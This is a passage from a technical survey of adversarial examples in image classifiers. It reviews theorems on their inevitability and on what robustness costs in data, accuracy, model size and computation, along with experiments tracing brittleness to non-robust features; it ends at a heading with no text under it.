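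A simpler network in the same study shows how a model can be almost perfect on average and still have errors close to ordinary inputs. Its decision boundary is an ellipsoid, $\sum_i \alpha_i z_i^2 = 1$, where the $z_i$ are the input's coordinates after a rotation. The network is right everywhere on both spheres if all 500 coefficients $\alpha_i$ lie between 0.59 and 1. After training on a million points, most of the coefficients lay outside that range, yet the network made no errors on 20 million random points. A random point has roughly equal shares of every coordinate, so the coefficients that are too high and those that are too low average out. An attacker moves the point towards the axes with bad coefficients, so that they no longer average out. When the researchers started the network from a perfect solution, ordinary training lowered the average loss but produced adversarial examples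 within 1,000 steps.

With an unlimited supply of fresh training points, however, the same network learned a perfect solution with no adversarial examples. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which applies only to models that make some errors. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes another way to build a robust classifier for this dataset. Two random points on a sphere of radius $r$ are almost always about $r\sqrt{2}$ apart. If you link all pairs of points whose distance is below a threshold slightly above $\sqrt{2}$, the points on the inner sphere form one tightly connected group, while those on the outer sphere stay isolated. Features computed from these links separate the classes robustly.

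The spheres are a counterexample to two popular explanations of adversarial examples, that they must lie off the data manifold and that they must come from some peculiarity of deep networks. The spheres are weaker evidence about photographs, as Gilmer and colleagues found when they looked for a similar limit on MNIST. They constructed an imaginary error region that contained 1% of the digits but was on average 6.59 away from a digit. An ordinary network with a 0.7% error rate had errors at an average distance of only 1.3. The imaginary region can be so far away because MNIST digits, unlike points on a sphere, vary a lot in a few directions and very little in most others. A flat boundary across one of the long directions can cut off 1% of the digits and still be far from the rest. So the error rate alone doesn't force errors on MNIST to be as close as they are.

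### Theorems about every possible classifier

In *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?* (2018), Shafahi, Huang and colleagues proved a result that applies even to classifiers that make no errors. The result assumes that inputs lie in the cube of legal images and that the classifier assigns class $c$ to at most half of the cube. At most one class can fill more than half, so the second assumption holds for all the others. The proof has three steps.

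1. The inputs that the classifier assigns to other classes fill at least half of the cube.
2. By an isoperimetric inequality for the cube, all but a fraction $e^{-\pi\varepsilon^2}/(2\pi\varepsilon)$ of its volume lies within an ℓ2 distance ε of those inputs. Only an image in the remaining fraction is safe from attack.
3. Suppose that the images of class $c$ are nowhere more than $U_c$ times as dense as they would be if they were spread evenly over the cube. Then at most $U_c$ times that fraction of them are safe.

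A random image of class $c$ is therefore either misclassified or within ε of an input with another label, with a probability of at least

$$1 - U_c\,\frac{e^{-\pi\varepsilon^2}}{2\pi\varepsilon}$$

(The original theorem had 2π in the exponent, a slip that Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, corrected from the proof.)

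With ε = 0.5, the bound is above zero only if $U_c$ is below about 7. Natural images are concentrated enough to make $U_c$ far larger. Even if the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image were independent and each spread evenly over half its range, $U_c$ would be $2^{3072}$. The theorem would then guarantee only that an adversarial example lies within a distance of about 26, which is more than the typical distance of 22.6 between two random points in the cube.

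The theorem covers every classifier, including one that always gives the answer a person would give. So if the bound is strong at a small ε, most images of the class must lie within ε of an image that a person would label differently. Such an altered image isn't an adversarial example in the usual sense, because its correct label has changed too. If people are robust on a dataset and networks are not, the bound for that dataset must be weak.

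Shafahi and colleagues call the question of whether adversarial examples are inevitable for real images ill-posed, and argue that vulnerability comes mainly from the data distribution rather than dimension. They support this with MNIST digits enlarged by replacing each pixel with a block of identical pixels. Doubling the width and height of the images quadruples the number of dimensions. Ordinary networks became much easier to fool as the digits grew, but they proved that the best possible classifier does not. It can average each block back to a single pixel, so each doubling of the width doubles the ℓ2 change an attacker needs. The ℓ2 change that adversarially trained networks could withstand also doubled each time.

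Shafahi and colleagues also compared MNIST digits enlarged to 56×56, which have 3,136 dimensions, with CIFAR-10 images, which have 3,072. The CIFAR-10 networks were far easier to fool, with or without adversarial training. They attribute this to the greater complexity of CIFAR-10 images, which they expect to be less crowded together and so to have a lower $U_c$. Dimension alone can't explain the difference, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of $U_c$, because the two datasets also differ in how hard they are to classify and in the distance between classes.

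### Data confined to small regions

Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023) note in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* that people classify images robustly, so no theorem can rule out robust classifiers for natural images. They show that a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class has nearly all of its images in a set whose volume is at most a constant times $e^{-n\varepsilon}$. They call such data "concentrated", which is confusing because concentration of measure in the earlier theorems concerns data that are spread out. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues use "localised" instead.

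Localisation is necessary because a robustly classified image must lie more than ε inside the region that the classifier assigns to its class, and in high dimensions almost all of a region's volume is close to its surface. The robustly classified images must therefore fit into a tiny fraction of that volume. For example, removing a layer 0.01 thick from a ball of radius 1 in 3,072 dimensions leaves about 4 parts in 100 trillion of its volume.

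Localisation alone doesn't guarantee that a robust classifier exists, because two classes could be confined to the same small set. Pal and colleagues therefore also require that only a small share of each class lie within 2ε of the sets that contain the other classes. A robust classifier then exists, with an error rate under attack no greater than the shares of images that break the two conditions. Yang and colleagues make a similar argument about separated classes, but theirs doesn't allow exceptions.

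One of their examples shows how the bounds of Shafahi and colleagues can fail to constrain localised data. On a high-dimensional sphere, the first class lies within 0.1 of a pole and the second is spread evenly over the rest of the sphere. The density of the first class grows without limit towards the pole, so the bound for that class is vacuous. A flat cut at distance 0.1 from the pole separates the classes robustly. An attacker with a budget of 0.01 can push only about a tenth of the first class across the cut, because that class's distances from the pole are spread evenly between 0 and 0.1. Almost all of the second class lies near the equator, too far from the cut to be pushed across it.

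Pal and colleagues stress that their result doesn't contradict the inevitability theorems, which assume data that is spread more evenly. Their result also gives no general method for finding the robust classifier. Computing it or learning it from a limited sample could still be infeasible.

### Testing the assumptions on real images

In June 2026, Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues tested whether real images are localised and whether attacks get easier as images get larger. They used photographs of vegetable seeds (15 classes), photographs of food (30 classes), and AI-generated pictures that a network had to trace to one of ten image generators. They shrank each high-resolution picture to several sizes to keep the content the same, whereas earlier comparisons across dimensions had mostly used different datasets or enlarged digits.

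To measure localisation, they drew the smallest box around all images of a class, with its sides along the directions in which the class varies most and least. They report $\lambda = -\ln V / n$, where $V$ is the box's volume and $n$ is the number of dimensions. For the seeds, the average λ rose from 0.80 at 32×32 pixels to 2.91 at 96×96, and the other datasets showed the same trend. The volume therefore shrinks at least exponentially with dimension. For a class in such a box, the bound of Shafahi and colleagues is informative only if the mean squared change per value exceeds roughly λ/π. For λ = 0.80, this threshold is 0.25, which corresponds to a typical change of half the full brightness range. Successful attacks needed a mean squared change of between a millionth and a ten-thousandth.

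The values of λ are uncertain. The method needs more images than dimensions, and 96×96 images have 27,648 dimensions, so the researchers made at least 30,000 pictures per class by flipping, rotating, cropping and compressing a few hundred or more originals. Because so few of the pictures are independent, the box is probably too thin in many directions, especially at the larger image sizes. But λ would have to be thousands of times too high for the bound to be useful.

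A theorem about evenly spread data therefore can't prove that a network trained on such images must have errors near ordinary inputs. Localisation doesn't prove that a robust network is possible either, because the classes may still be too close together. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues consider it intractable to check whether the classes in real image distributions are far enough apart.

They then attacked 192 networks, covering every combination of four architectures, four sizes, three datasets and four defence settings (no defence, adversarial training or one of two kinds of image clean-up). For each network, they measured how large a change PGD needed to fool it on 90% of the images it had classified correctly. The table gives the results for the most robust network at each size, with the mean squared changes converted into brightness levels and ℓ2 lengths.

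| Dataset | Typical change per value, 64×64 | Typical change per value, 400×400 | ℓ2 length, 64×64 | ℓ2 length, 400×400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeds | 6.6 levels | 1.7 levels | 2.9 | 4.6 |
| Food | 4.5 levels | 1.9 levels | 2.0 | 5.2 |
| Image generators | 2.2 levels | 0.4 levels | 0.9 | 1.2 |

Larger images were easier to attack in the sense that each pixel needed a smaller change, and this trend held across architectures and defences. The total length of the change still increased, because the 400×400 images have 39 times as many values as the 64×64 ones. Forcing a particular wrong label required a larger change than causing any wrong label. On the food images, the mean squared change was 3.6 times as large at 64×64 and 2.6 times as large at 400×400.

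Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the trend comes from geometry, from the data or from the networks. The averaging argument for enlarged digits is evidence against geometry as the cause. A classifier for 400×400 images could shrink each one to 64×64 and pass it to the smaller network. Averaging pixels never increases the mean squared change, so fooling this classifier would take at least as large a change per value as fooling the smaller network. It would also have the smaller network's clean accuracy, which was typically lower than that of the large networks. The large networks therefore acquired their extra fragility in training, possibly along with the fine detail that makes them more accurate.

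## Theorems on what robustness costs in data, model size, accuracy and computation

Even where a robust classifier exists, training may not find it, because robustness can require more training examples, weights or computing time than clean accuracy does. It can also require giving up some clean accuracy. Researchers have proved theorems about each of these requirements, but always in simplified settings, so how well they apply to photographs depends on their assumptions.

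### Data

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, analysed a $d$-dimensional dataset with two classes, labelled +1 and −1. Inputs of one class are centred on a vector $\theta$ and those of the other on $-\theta$. The vector has length $\sqrt{d}$, so its coordinates have a typical size of 1. Each coordinate of an input has independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, which may be as large as a constant times $d^{1/4}$.

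With one training example, a learner can, with high probability, get at least 99% of new unperturbed inputs right. It multiplies the example by its label and uses the result as the weights of a linear classifier. To get 99% right under an ℓ∞ attack with budget ε, the learner can average these products over $n$ examples, where $n$ is at least a constant times $\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}$. When the noise is at the top of the allowed range, no learning method with fewer than about $\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}/\log d$ examples gets much more than half of the inputs right under this attack, which is no better than always giving the same answer.

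Suppose $d$ = 3,072, every value of θ is +1 or −1, and σ = 4. A single value then has the right sign only about 60% of the time, but a classifier built from one example typically gets about 99.9% of new inputs right. An attacker who can change each value by 0.5 reduces its accuracy to about 2%. Noise in the example gives the weights an average size of 3.3, when 1 would be enough. The correct class leads by 1 per value on average, but the attacker can take away 0.5 × 3.3, or 1.65. Averaging 16 examples cancels most of the noise, so the attacker can take away only 0.58 and almost every attack fails.

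The lower bound comes from the learner's remaining uncertainty about the centre. Let $z$ be its best estimate after $n$ examples. As far as the learner can tell, new inputs of the two classes scatter equally widely around $z$ and $-z$. If every coordinate of $z$ is within the budget, an attacker can subtract $z$ from inputs of the first class and add it to inputs of the second. Both classes then scatter around zero, and no classifier can separate them. With few noisy examples, $z$ is small enough to fit within the budget. The same shift works against every learning method, so adversarial examples transfer between models even in this simple setting.

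The weakest assumption is that the learner knows nothing in advance about where the centre lies. Schmidt and colleagues point out that a network's architecture may encode useful knowledge about images, and that real images may be less noisy than their model. The amount of extra data needed is also modest. For CIFAR-10, √d is only about 55, so robustness needs far fewer examples than one for every cell in the coverage argument. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) credits Bhagoji and colleagues with extending the √d gap from the ℓ∞ norm to other norms.

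The number of examples needed for robustness also depends on the form of the data. In a second model, each value is either +1 or −1 and matches the pattern of its class slightly more than half the time. One example is again enough for clean accuracy, and linear classifiers again need about √d examples for robustness. But a classifier that first rounds each value to the nearer of +1 and −1 undoes every change smaller than 1, so it needs only one example for robustness too. MNIST digits are nearly black and white, and Schmidt and colleagues found that networks with a thresholding layer needed far fewer digits to become robust. On CIFAR-10, thresholding made no significant difference.

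Their other experiments are also consistent with a shortage of data. An adversarially trained network learned to classify the attacked CIFAR-10 training images almost perfectly, but classified only 47% of attacked test images correctly, against about 87% of clean ones. On a dataset of photographed house numbers with more than 600,000 training images, clean accuracy levelled off well before robust accuracy did as the training set grew. Neither experiment tests the √d growth, because the number of dimensions stayed the same in each.

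Learning theorists also study how many examples a learner needs under the worst-case data distribution. For ordinary learning, this number is proportional to the VC dimension of the set of classifiers under consideration, which is the largest number of inputs that those classifiers can label in every possible combination. *Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance* (2025) still described the known bounds for robust learning as exponential in the VC dimension. Two 2026 papers, *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* and Hanneke and Shaeiri's *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, reduced this to a linear dependence. In the worst case, robust learning therefore needs at most a constant factor more examples than ordinary learning, whatever changes the attacker may make.

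Hanneke and Shaeiri's learner draws random subsets of the training data, keeping each example with probability one half. On each subset it picks the classifier with the fewest errors under attack, and it predicts by a vote of these classifiers. The proof assumes that some classifier in the set is fully robust. If the vote fails on an attacked example that the learner left out of training, at least half of the classifiers trained without that example are wrong on its attacked version, while every classifier trained with it is right. A classifier's errors therefore reveal information about which examples were missing from its training subset. Classifiers with VC dimension $v$ can produce only a limited number of error patterns, too few to reveal much, so the vote fails on at most $60v$ of the examples when each is left out in turn.

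This is compatible with the √d theorem, because the two Gaussian clouds are an unusually easy case for ordinary learning. Linear classifiers in 3,072 dimensions have a VC dimension of about 3,072, so the worst case requires thousands of examples with or without an attacker. Learning to separate the two clouds takes one example without an attacker and up to about √d examples with an attacker.

The guarantee is of little use for today's networks. If a network had a VC dimension of ten million, a bound of $60v/m$ on the robust error would fall to 10% only with $m$ = 6 billion examples. The guarantee also applies to the vote, not to a single adversarially trained network. Hanneke and Shaeiri cite an earlier result by Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, who built a set of classifiers with VC dimension one from which no learner can reliably pick a robust member, however much data it has. *Algorithms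 for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) gives an example in which robustness needs no extra data if the classifier may fail on a small share of the allowed changes, but attackers search for those rare failures.

### Accuracy

More data can't help if the patterns that make a classifier accurate are easy to reverse. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues built a dataset with such patterns in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018). The label $y$ is +1 or −1. One strong feature equals $y$ with probability $p$ and $-y$ otherwise. Each of $d$ weak features has mean $\eta y$ and standard deviation 1. With $\eta = 3/\sqrt{d}$, each weak feature is almost useless alone, but their average has the right sign more than 99% of the time.

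For $d$ = 3,072, η is about 0.054. An attacker who can change every feature by 2η, or about 0.11, moves the mean of the weak features from $\eta y$ to $-\eta y$, so that they look exactly like those of the other class. The strong feature is too far from zero for such a change to reverse it. Tsipras and colleagues prove that any classifier with a clean accuracy of at least $1-\delta$ then has

$$\text{robust accuracy} \le \frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

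When $p$ = 0.95, the strong feature is wrong and contradicts the weak ones in 5% of clean inputs. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy makes errors on only 1% of all inputs, so it can follow the strong feature in at most a fifth of these conflicts. After the attacker reverses the weak features, the 95% of inputs whose strong feature is correct look just like natural conflicts. The classifier again follows the strong feature in at most a fifth of them, so its robust accuracy is at most 0.95 × 0.2, or 19%.

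At a clean accuracy of 96%, the limit rises to 76%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature scores 95% with or without an attack. Robustness therefore lowers clean accuracy on this dataset by about five percentage points, even with unlimited training data.

The theorem depends on the assumption that $p$ is below 1, which means robust features alone can't always identify the class. Tsipras and colleagues acknowledge that people seem to be a counterexample for images. They reply that people score below networks on some benchmarks, and that networks may depend on fragile features even where a robust and accurate classifier exists.

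Their experiments show that the size of the loss varies with the dataset and the budget:

| Dataset and ℓ∞ budget | Clean accuracy, ordinary training | Clean accuracy, adversarial training | Robust accuracy, ordinary training | Robust accuracy, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 99.31% | 99.36% | 29.45% | 95.05% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 99.31% | 97.37% | 0.00% | 89.92% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 92.20% | 89.64% | 0.99% | 69.92% |
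| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 92.20% | 79.57% | 0.00% | 41.93% |

The separation between classes that Yang and colleagues measured suggests that the accuracy lost on CIFAR-10 may instead be a fault of training. If the separation holds for all images, an accurate and robust classifier exists, so the loss is avoidable. The dataset of Tsipras and colleagues has no such separation.

Two further experiments by Tsipras and colleagues give their view some support. When they trained linear classifiers to tell handwritten 5s from 7s, adding weakly predictive pixels raised clean accuracy and lowered robustness, as in their model. They also found that adversarial training sometimes improved clean accuracy when there were few training examples, especially on MNIST, but that ordinary training gave higher clean accuracy when there were more. If the trade-off were due only to a shortage of data, more data would seem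 likely to have the opposite effect. But *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap* (2020) analyses a simple binary model in which the gap between robust and ordinary classifiers can widen up to a critical number of examples and then close. A gap that is still widening at 50,000 images could therefore be temporary.

### Model size

A network's Lipschitz constant is the largest ratio between a change in its output and the ℓ2 length of the input change that caused it. If the output must move by 1 to change the label and the constant is 2, an attacker needs a change of length at least 0.5. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved that a model needs many parameters to fit noisy data with a small Lipschitz constant. Their law of robustness states that

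$$\mathrm{Lip}(f) \gtrsim \frac{\gamma}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}$$

where $n$ is the number of training examples, $d$ their dimension and $p$ the number of parameters. The labels contain random noise with average variance σ², and γ is the amount by which the mean squared training error falls below σ². The sign ≳ hides constants and logarithmic factors. About $n$ parameters can suffice to fit the data at all, but a smooth fit, with a Lipschitz constant that doesn't grow with $n$ or $d$, takes about $nd$.

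The idea of the proof is easiest to see when the labels are coin flips.

1. Fix one function with Lipschitz constant $L$ before drawing any data. Because of concentration of measure, a smooth function has nearly the same value on almost all inputs. It can be close to +1 or to −1 on most of them, but on the other label it succeeds with a probability of only about $e^{-d/L^2}$ per example.
2. The examples are independent, so the function fits all $n$ of them with a probability of about $e^{-nd/L^2}$.
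3. A model with $p$ parameters of moderate size can represent only about $e^{p}$ noticeably different functions. For one of them to have a fair chance of fitting the data, $p$ must be at least about $nd/L^2$.

Multiplying CIFAR-10's 50,000 images by their 3,072 dimensions gives a requirement of 153.6 million parameters. But Bubeck and Sellke expect the relevant dimension to be an effective one, closer to that of the data manifold. An effective dimension of 20 would reduce the requirement to 1 million. Since the law also omits constant factors, it doesn't determine whether a network with ten million parameters is large enough.

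Bubeck and Sellke make a similar comparison for other datasets and call it highly speculative. For MNIST they assume between 15 and 150 effective dimensions, which gives a requirement of 1 to 10 million parameters. In experiments by Mądry and colleagues, robust accuracy on MNIST jumped from about 10% to 90% at roughly 200,000 parameters and reached about 95% at 3 million. For ImageNet, Bubeck and Sellke estimate 10 to 100 billion parameters, and suggest that robust networks may not exist yet because current ones are a couple of orders of magnitude too small. That estimate depends on an effective dimension in the thousands. With the 26 to 43 dimensions that Pope and colleagues estimated, the requirement is 400 to 600 million parameters, a size that robustly trained networks had already reached. Bubeck and Sellke defend a higher figure by arguing that data confined to a small region can behave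 as if they had more dimensions.

Bubeck and Sellke's own construction shows why size isn't sufficient for robust accuracy on new images. With $n(d+1)$ parameters, a model can store every training image and its label. Its output equals the stored label at each training image and fades smoothly to zero at a fixed distance from it. When the training images are well separated, this model fits them perfectly and has a small Lipschitz constant, but it outputs zero for a new image that is far from all of them. A large network can fit the training data smoothly, but the law doesn't guarantee that training will find a smooth fit or that such a fit will be correct on new images. Bubeck and Sellke call the relation between training error, smoothness and robust accuracy on new data an open problem.

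The law's weakest assumption is label noise. Without it, a small model could contain a smooth function that is always right. CIFAR-10's labels have little noise, so Bubeck and Sellke suggest treating the hard part of the task, on which good models still make errors, as noise. The law also doesn't apply if training stops before the network fits the noise, and they cite experiments in which early stopping improved robustness. Compressing a large network into a small one doesn't avoid the bound, which applies to the small network however it was produced.

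Later work relaxes other assumptions:

- *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (2026) covers a broader class of data distributions, mixtures of unlike distributions, models with several outputs, and examples that depend on one another. All four results still require a fit below the noise level.
- *The Price of Robustness* (2026) derives a version for classifiers, again with about $nd$ parameters. Smaller models can fit the training data but must have either steep scores or low confidence.
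- *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (2026) removes the limit on the size of the weights, at the price of one logarithmic factor. Bubeck and Sellke had already shown that three-layer networks with unlimited weights can break the law.
- *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* drops the requirement that the data show concentration of measure. *Does Order Matter* (2026) gives its bound on the Lipschitz constant for general bounded data as of order $n^{1/d}$. For CIFAR-10, that expression is 1.004 with 3,072 dimensions and 1.7 with 20, so hardly any constraint is left.

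### Computation

Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018), in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, list four mutually exclusive reasons why known methods might fail to produce a robust classifier: none exists, finding one takes too much data, there is enough data but the computation is infeasible, or nobody has found the right algorithm yet. They argue that a shortage of data is not the explanation and show that infeasible computation could be.

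Their argument about data assumes a finite list of candidate classifiers, at least one of which is robust for the task. The learner tests every candidate on the training data under attack and keeps the one with the fewest errors. The number of examples it needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates. With $2^{3,072}$ candidates, the learner needs a few thousand examples multiplied by a factor that depends on the acceptable error rate. But it would have to test every candidate, which no computer could do.

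The result extends to classes whose inputs resemble the output of a generator network. The sufficient number of examples is then roughly the generator's number of weights times its number of layers, up to a logarithmic factor. For a generator with ten million weights, this is more than ten million examples, or over 200 times the 50,000 images in the CIFAR-10 training set. The result is therefore evidence against needing astronomically many images, but 50,000 could still be too few.

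To show that computation can be the obstacle, Bubeck and colleagues constructed a task in which inputs of both classes look like Gaussian noise in all but a few secret directions. Along each of these directions, the values of each class cluster around a set of points, and the points of one class lie between those of the other. The researchers chose the clusters so that the averages of the values, their squares, their cubes and many higher powers match those of Gaussian noise. Someone who knew the directions could separate the classes robustly by checking which clusters an input falls into. A number of examples proportional to $d$ is enough to determine the directions.

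Bubeck and colleagues show that algorithms cannot find the directions efficiently if they use the data only through approximate averages, as logistic regression and stochastic gradient descent do. The pattern hardly affects these averages unless the algorithm already queries nearly the right directions. The number of queries needed therefore grows exponentially with a power of $d$, even if each answer is extremely precise.

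Adding one more input value, which is 0 for one class and a small number ρ for the other, lets a linear classifier easily learn to classify clean inputs accurately. But an attacker who can change inputs by more than ρ can erase this difference, and the classifier then has to rely on the hidden pattern. Algorithms of this type cannot feasibly find a robust classifier that does even slightly better than chance.

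The obvious weakness is that the task is artificial. Bubeck and colleagues say the most important open question is whether a similar result holds for natural data, and note that there is no agreed definition of a natural distribution of images. Their theorem also doesn't cover methods, such as nearest-neighbour classification, that don't rely on averages. The researchers expect these methods to need exponentially many examples on this task, but haven't proved it.

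### Which costs can occur together

The theorems don't contradict one another, because they concern different datasets or different quantities. But some are more compatible than others as explanations of brittleness on a single dataset.

Needing more data also means needing a larger model. If robustness on CIFAR-10 required √3,072, or about 55, times as many images, the law of robustness would raise the required number of parameters by the same factor, to about 55 million with 20 effective dimensions and 8.5 billion with 3,072. Computation can be a further obstacle. In the task of Bubeck and colleagues, no feasible amount of extra data would help an algorithm that works through averages, which is evidence against explaining brittleness purely by a shortage of data. On other tasks, an efficient algorithm might just need more examples than an exhaustive search would.

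The accuracy theorem is harder to combine with the others. It applies where no classifier is both robust and nearly perfect, whereas a shortage of data or computation matters most where such a classifier exists but is hard to find. These two explanations can't account for the same lost accuracy, and we can't tell from the loss alone which is responsible. In the task with the hidden pattern, ordinary training would reach 100% clean accuracy, and efficient adversarial training would do little better than chance. These results alone would suggest a severe trade-off, although an accurate and robust classifier exists. Adding data or computation should shrink the loss if a shortage of them is the cause, but some loss will remain if the trade-off lies in the images themselves.

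## Experiments that trace brittleness to predictive features in the data

Tsipras and colleagues built their trade-off into an artificial dataset by giving it many weak patterns that an attacker could reverse. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that ordinary photographs contain such patterns too, and that networks are brittle because they have learned to use them. People don't notice these patterns, but training a network only for accuracy doesn't favor an ear or a tail over any other clue that predicts the label equally well.

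According to the coverage argument, the errors occur because no training image determines the correct answer for inputs very close to a photograph. But if Ilyas and colleagues are right, the network learns from its training images the behaviour that attackers exploit, and it would learn that behaviour better from more images of the same kind.

### Useful and robustly useful features

Ilyas and colleagues define their terms for two classes, with the label $y$ equal to +1 or −1. A feature is any function $f$ that turns an input into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the data. It could measure how furry an animal looks, or something that no person would think of measuring. A feature is ρ-useful, for some ρ above zero, if it correlates with the label:

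$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[y\cdot f(x)\right] \ge \rho$$

It is γ-robustly useful if the correlation is still at least γ after an attacker has altered every input by the worst $\delta$ in the set $S$ of allowed changes:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\min_{\delta \in S}\; y\,f(x+\delta)\right] \ge \gamma$$

A useful, non-robust feature has a ρ clearly above zero but fails the second condition for every γ ≥ 0, so an attacker can reverse its correlation with the label.

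Suppose each input consists of two values with Gaussian noise, and the attacker can change an input by up to 0.2 in ℓ2 norm.

| | First value | Second value |
|---|---|---|
| Averages for the two classes | +1 and −1 | +0.1 and −0.1 |
| Standard deviation within a class | 1 | 0.05 |
| Accuracy of a classifier that uses only this value | 84% | 98% |
| Usefulness | 0.71 | 0.89 |
| Usefulness under attack | 0.57 | −0.89 |

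The most accurate classifier weights each value by its average divided by its variance, which gives 1 for the first value and 40 for the second. It classifies 98.7% of clean inputs correctly, but only about 9% under attack. A classifier that ignores the second value is 84% accurate on clean inputs and 79% accurate under attack. Ilyas and colleagues analyse data of this type and prove, for a slightly simplified version of the problem, that adversarial training makes the classifier treat each value as noisier than it is. This removes most of the weight from values that vary little within a class.

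In this example, making a classifier robust lowers its accuracy. Ilyas and colleagues also describe a dataset for which a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists, but ordinary training produces a fragile one because a fragile feature also predicts the label. Their hypothesis therefore doesn't require the trade-off that Tsipras and colleagues proved.

### Rebuilding images from what a robust network uses

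Nobody can list the features of a photograph, so Ilyas and colleagues used trained networks as stand-ins. They treated the numbers in a network's last layer before the class scores as the features that it uses. Their first experiment tried to remove non-robust features from CIFAR-10:

1. They adversarially trained a network with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5.
2. For each training image, they picked another training image at random. They adjusted its pixels over 1,000 steps to bring the robust network's features for it as close as possible to those for the first image.
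3. They gave the rebuilt image the label of the first image.
4. They trained a new network on the rebuilt images in the ordinary way, without any attacks, and tested it on the normal test set.

Patterns that the robust network does not use should stay roughly as they were in the randomly picked image, so they should not predict the label. As a control, the researchers rebuilt the images with an ordinary network instead.

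| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.25 | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Ordinary, images rebuilt with the robust network | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Ordinary, images rebuilt with the ordinary network | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

A new network trained in the ordinary way on the images rebuilt with the robust network had a robust accuracy of 48% at the smaller budget. Stronger attacks, with up to 2,500 steps of PGD, didn't noticeably reduce this accuracy. The result also held when the new network had a different architecture, so the images don't just encode the robust network's weights.

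The new network is still much less robust than the one used to rebuild the images. Its robust accuracy was 77% on its own training images, 62% on rebuilt images it hadn't seen and 48% on normal test images, so overfitting and the unusual look of the rebuilt images both contribute to the gap. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* and measured a robust accuracy of only 2.0% under the usual ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, compared with 61.6% for adversarial training.

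The experiment shows that changing only the training images can make an ordinarily trained network less brittle, at least against small ℓ2 perturbations. The researchers needed an adversarially trained network to make those images, so the method doesn't avoid adversarial training. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that it resembles distillation, in which one model learns to imitate another.

### Learning from images that look mislabelled

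The second experiment tests whether non-robust features can teach a network to classify normal photographs:

1. Ilyas and colleagues trained an ordinary network on CIFAR-10.
2. For each training image, they chose a target class. In one version they chose it at random, and in another they always took the next class in the list, so that cats became deer and dogs became frogs.
3. They used 100 steps of PGD to make the network assign the image to the target class. The ℓ2 budget was 0.5, or about two brightness levels per value when spread evenly.
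4. They replaced the image's label with the target class.
5. They trained a new network from scratch on these images and labels, and tested it on unaltered images with their correct labels.

To a person, nearly all the labels in the new training set look wrong. The researchers also ran the experiment on a subset of ImageNet with nine groups of animals.

| Training set | Accuracy on normal CIFAR-10 test images | Accuracy on normal ImageNet-subset test images |
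|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Attacked images, random target labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Attacked images, labels shifted by one class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The CIFAR-10 figures are easier to interpret because random guessing scores 10%. In the ImageNet subset, 118 of the 203 original classes are dogs, so always answering "dog" would score about 58% if every class has the same number of test images.

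The most surprising result comes from the training set with shifted labels, where every picture that looks like a cat is labelled "deer". A network that learned from visible shapes would label real cats as deer and get almost every test image wrong. But the new network labelled 43.7% of the test images correctly and gave the shifted label to only 16.2%. Its only evidence of what a deer looks like came from tiny changes to pictures of cats. Since those changes helped it recognise photographs of deer, they must resemble something in those photographs. If the attack had only exploited a quirk of the first network, training on the changes would not have helped the new network classify normal images.

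In a control that supports this reading, Ilyas and colleagues made the shifted-label set by attacking an adversarially trained network instead. Such small changes could rarely alter that network's answer, so they added few predictive patterns. The network then trained on this set got 5.8% of test images right and gave the shifted label to 65.5%, as expected if it had learned from the visible shapes.

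The experiment shows that a large collection of adversarial examples contains enough predictive patterns to train a classifier, though some of the examples may contain none. Ilyas and colleagues state that brittleness may also have other causes, but they argue that networks will remain vulnerable as long as useful non-robust features exist and training doesn't discourage their use.

### Why adversarial examples transfer

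Adversarial examples can transfer between networks that share no training images, which is puzzling if the errors are accidents of training. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* compares networks to hastily written computer programs, which would be unlikely to share a bug. But if the errors come from predictive patterns in the data, separately trained networks will learn many of the same patterns, and a change to an image that reverses a pattern for one network will often reverse it for another.

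To test this explanation, Ilyas and colleagues trained networks of five architectures on the shifted-label images, which they had made by attacking a ResNet-50, a common image-recognition network. They also measured how often adversarial examples from the ResNet-50 fooled ordinarily trained networks of each architecture. These examples more often fooled the architectures that learned more from the shifted-label images. This is weak evidence because it comes from only five architectures, and how similar each one is to the ResNet-50 in general could explain both results.

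### The exchange in *Distill*

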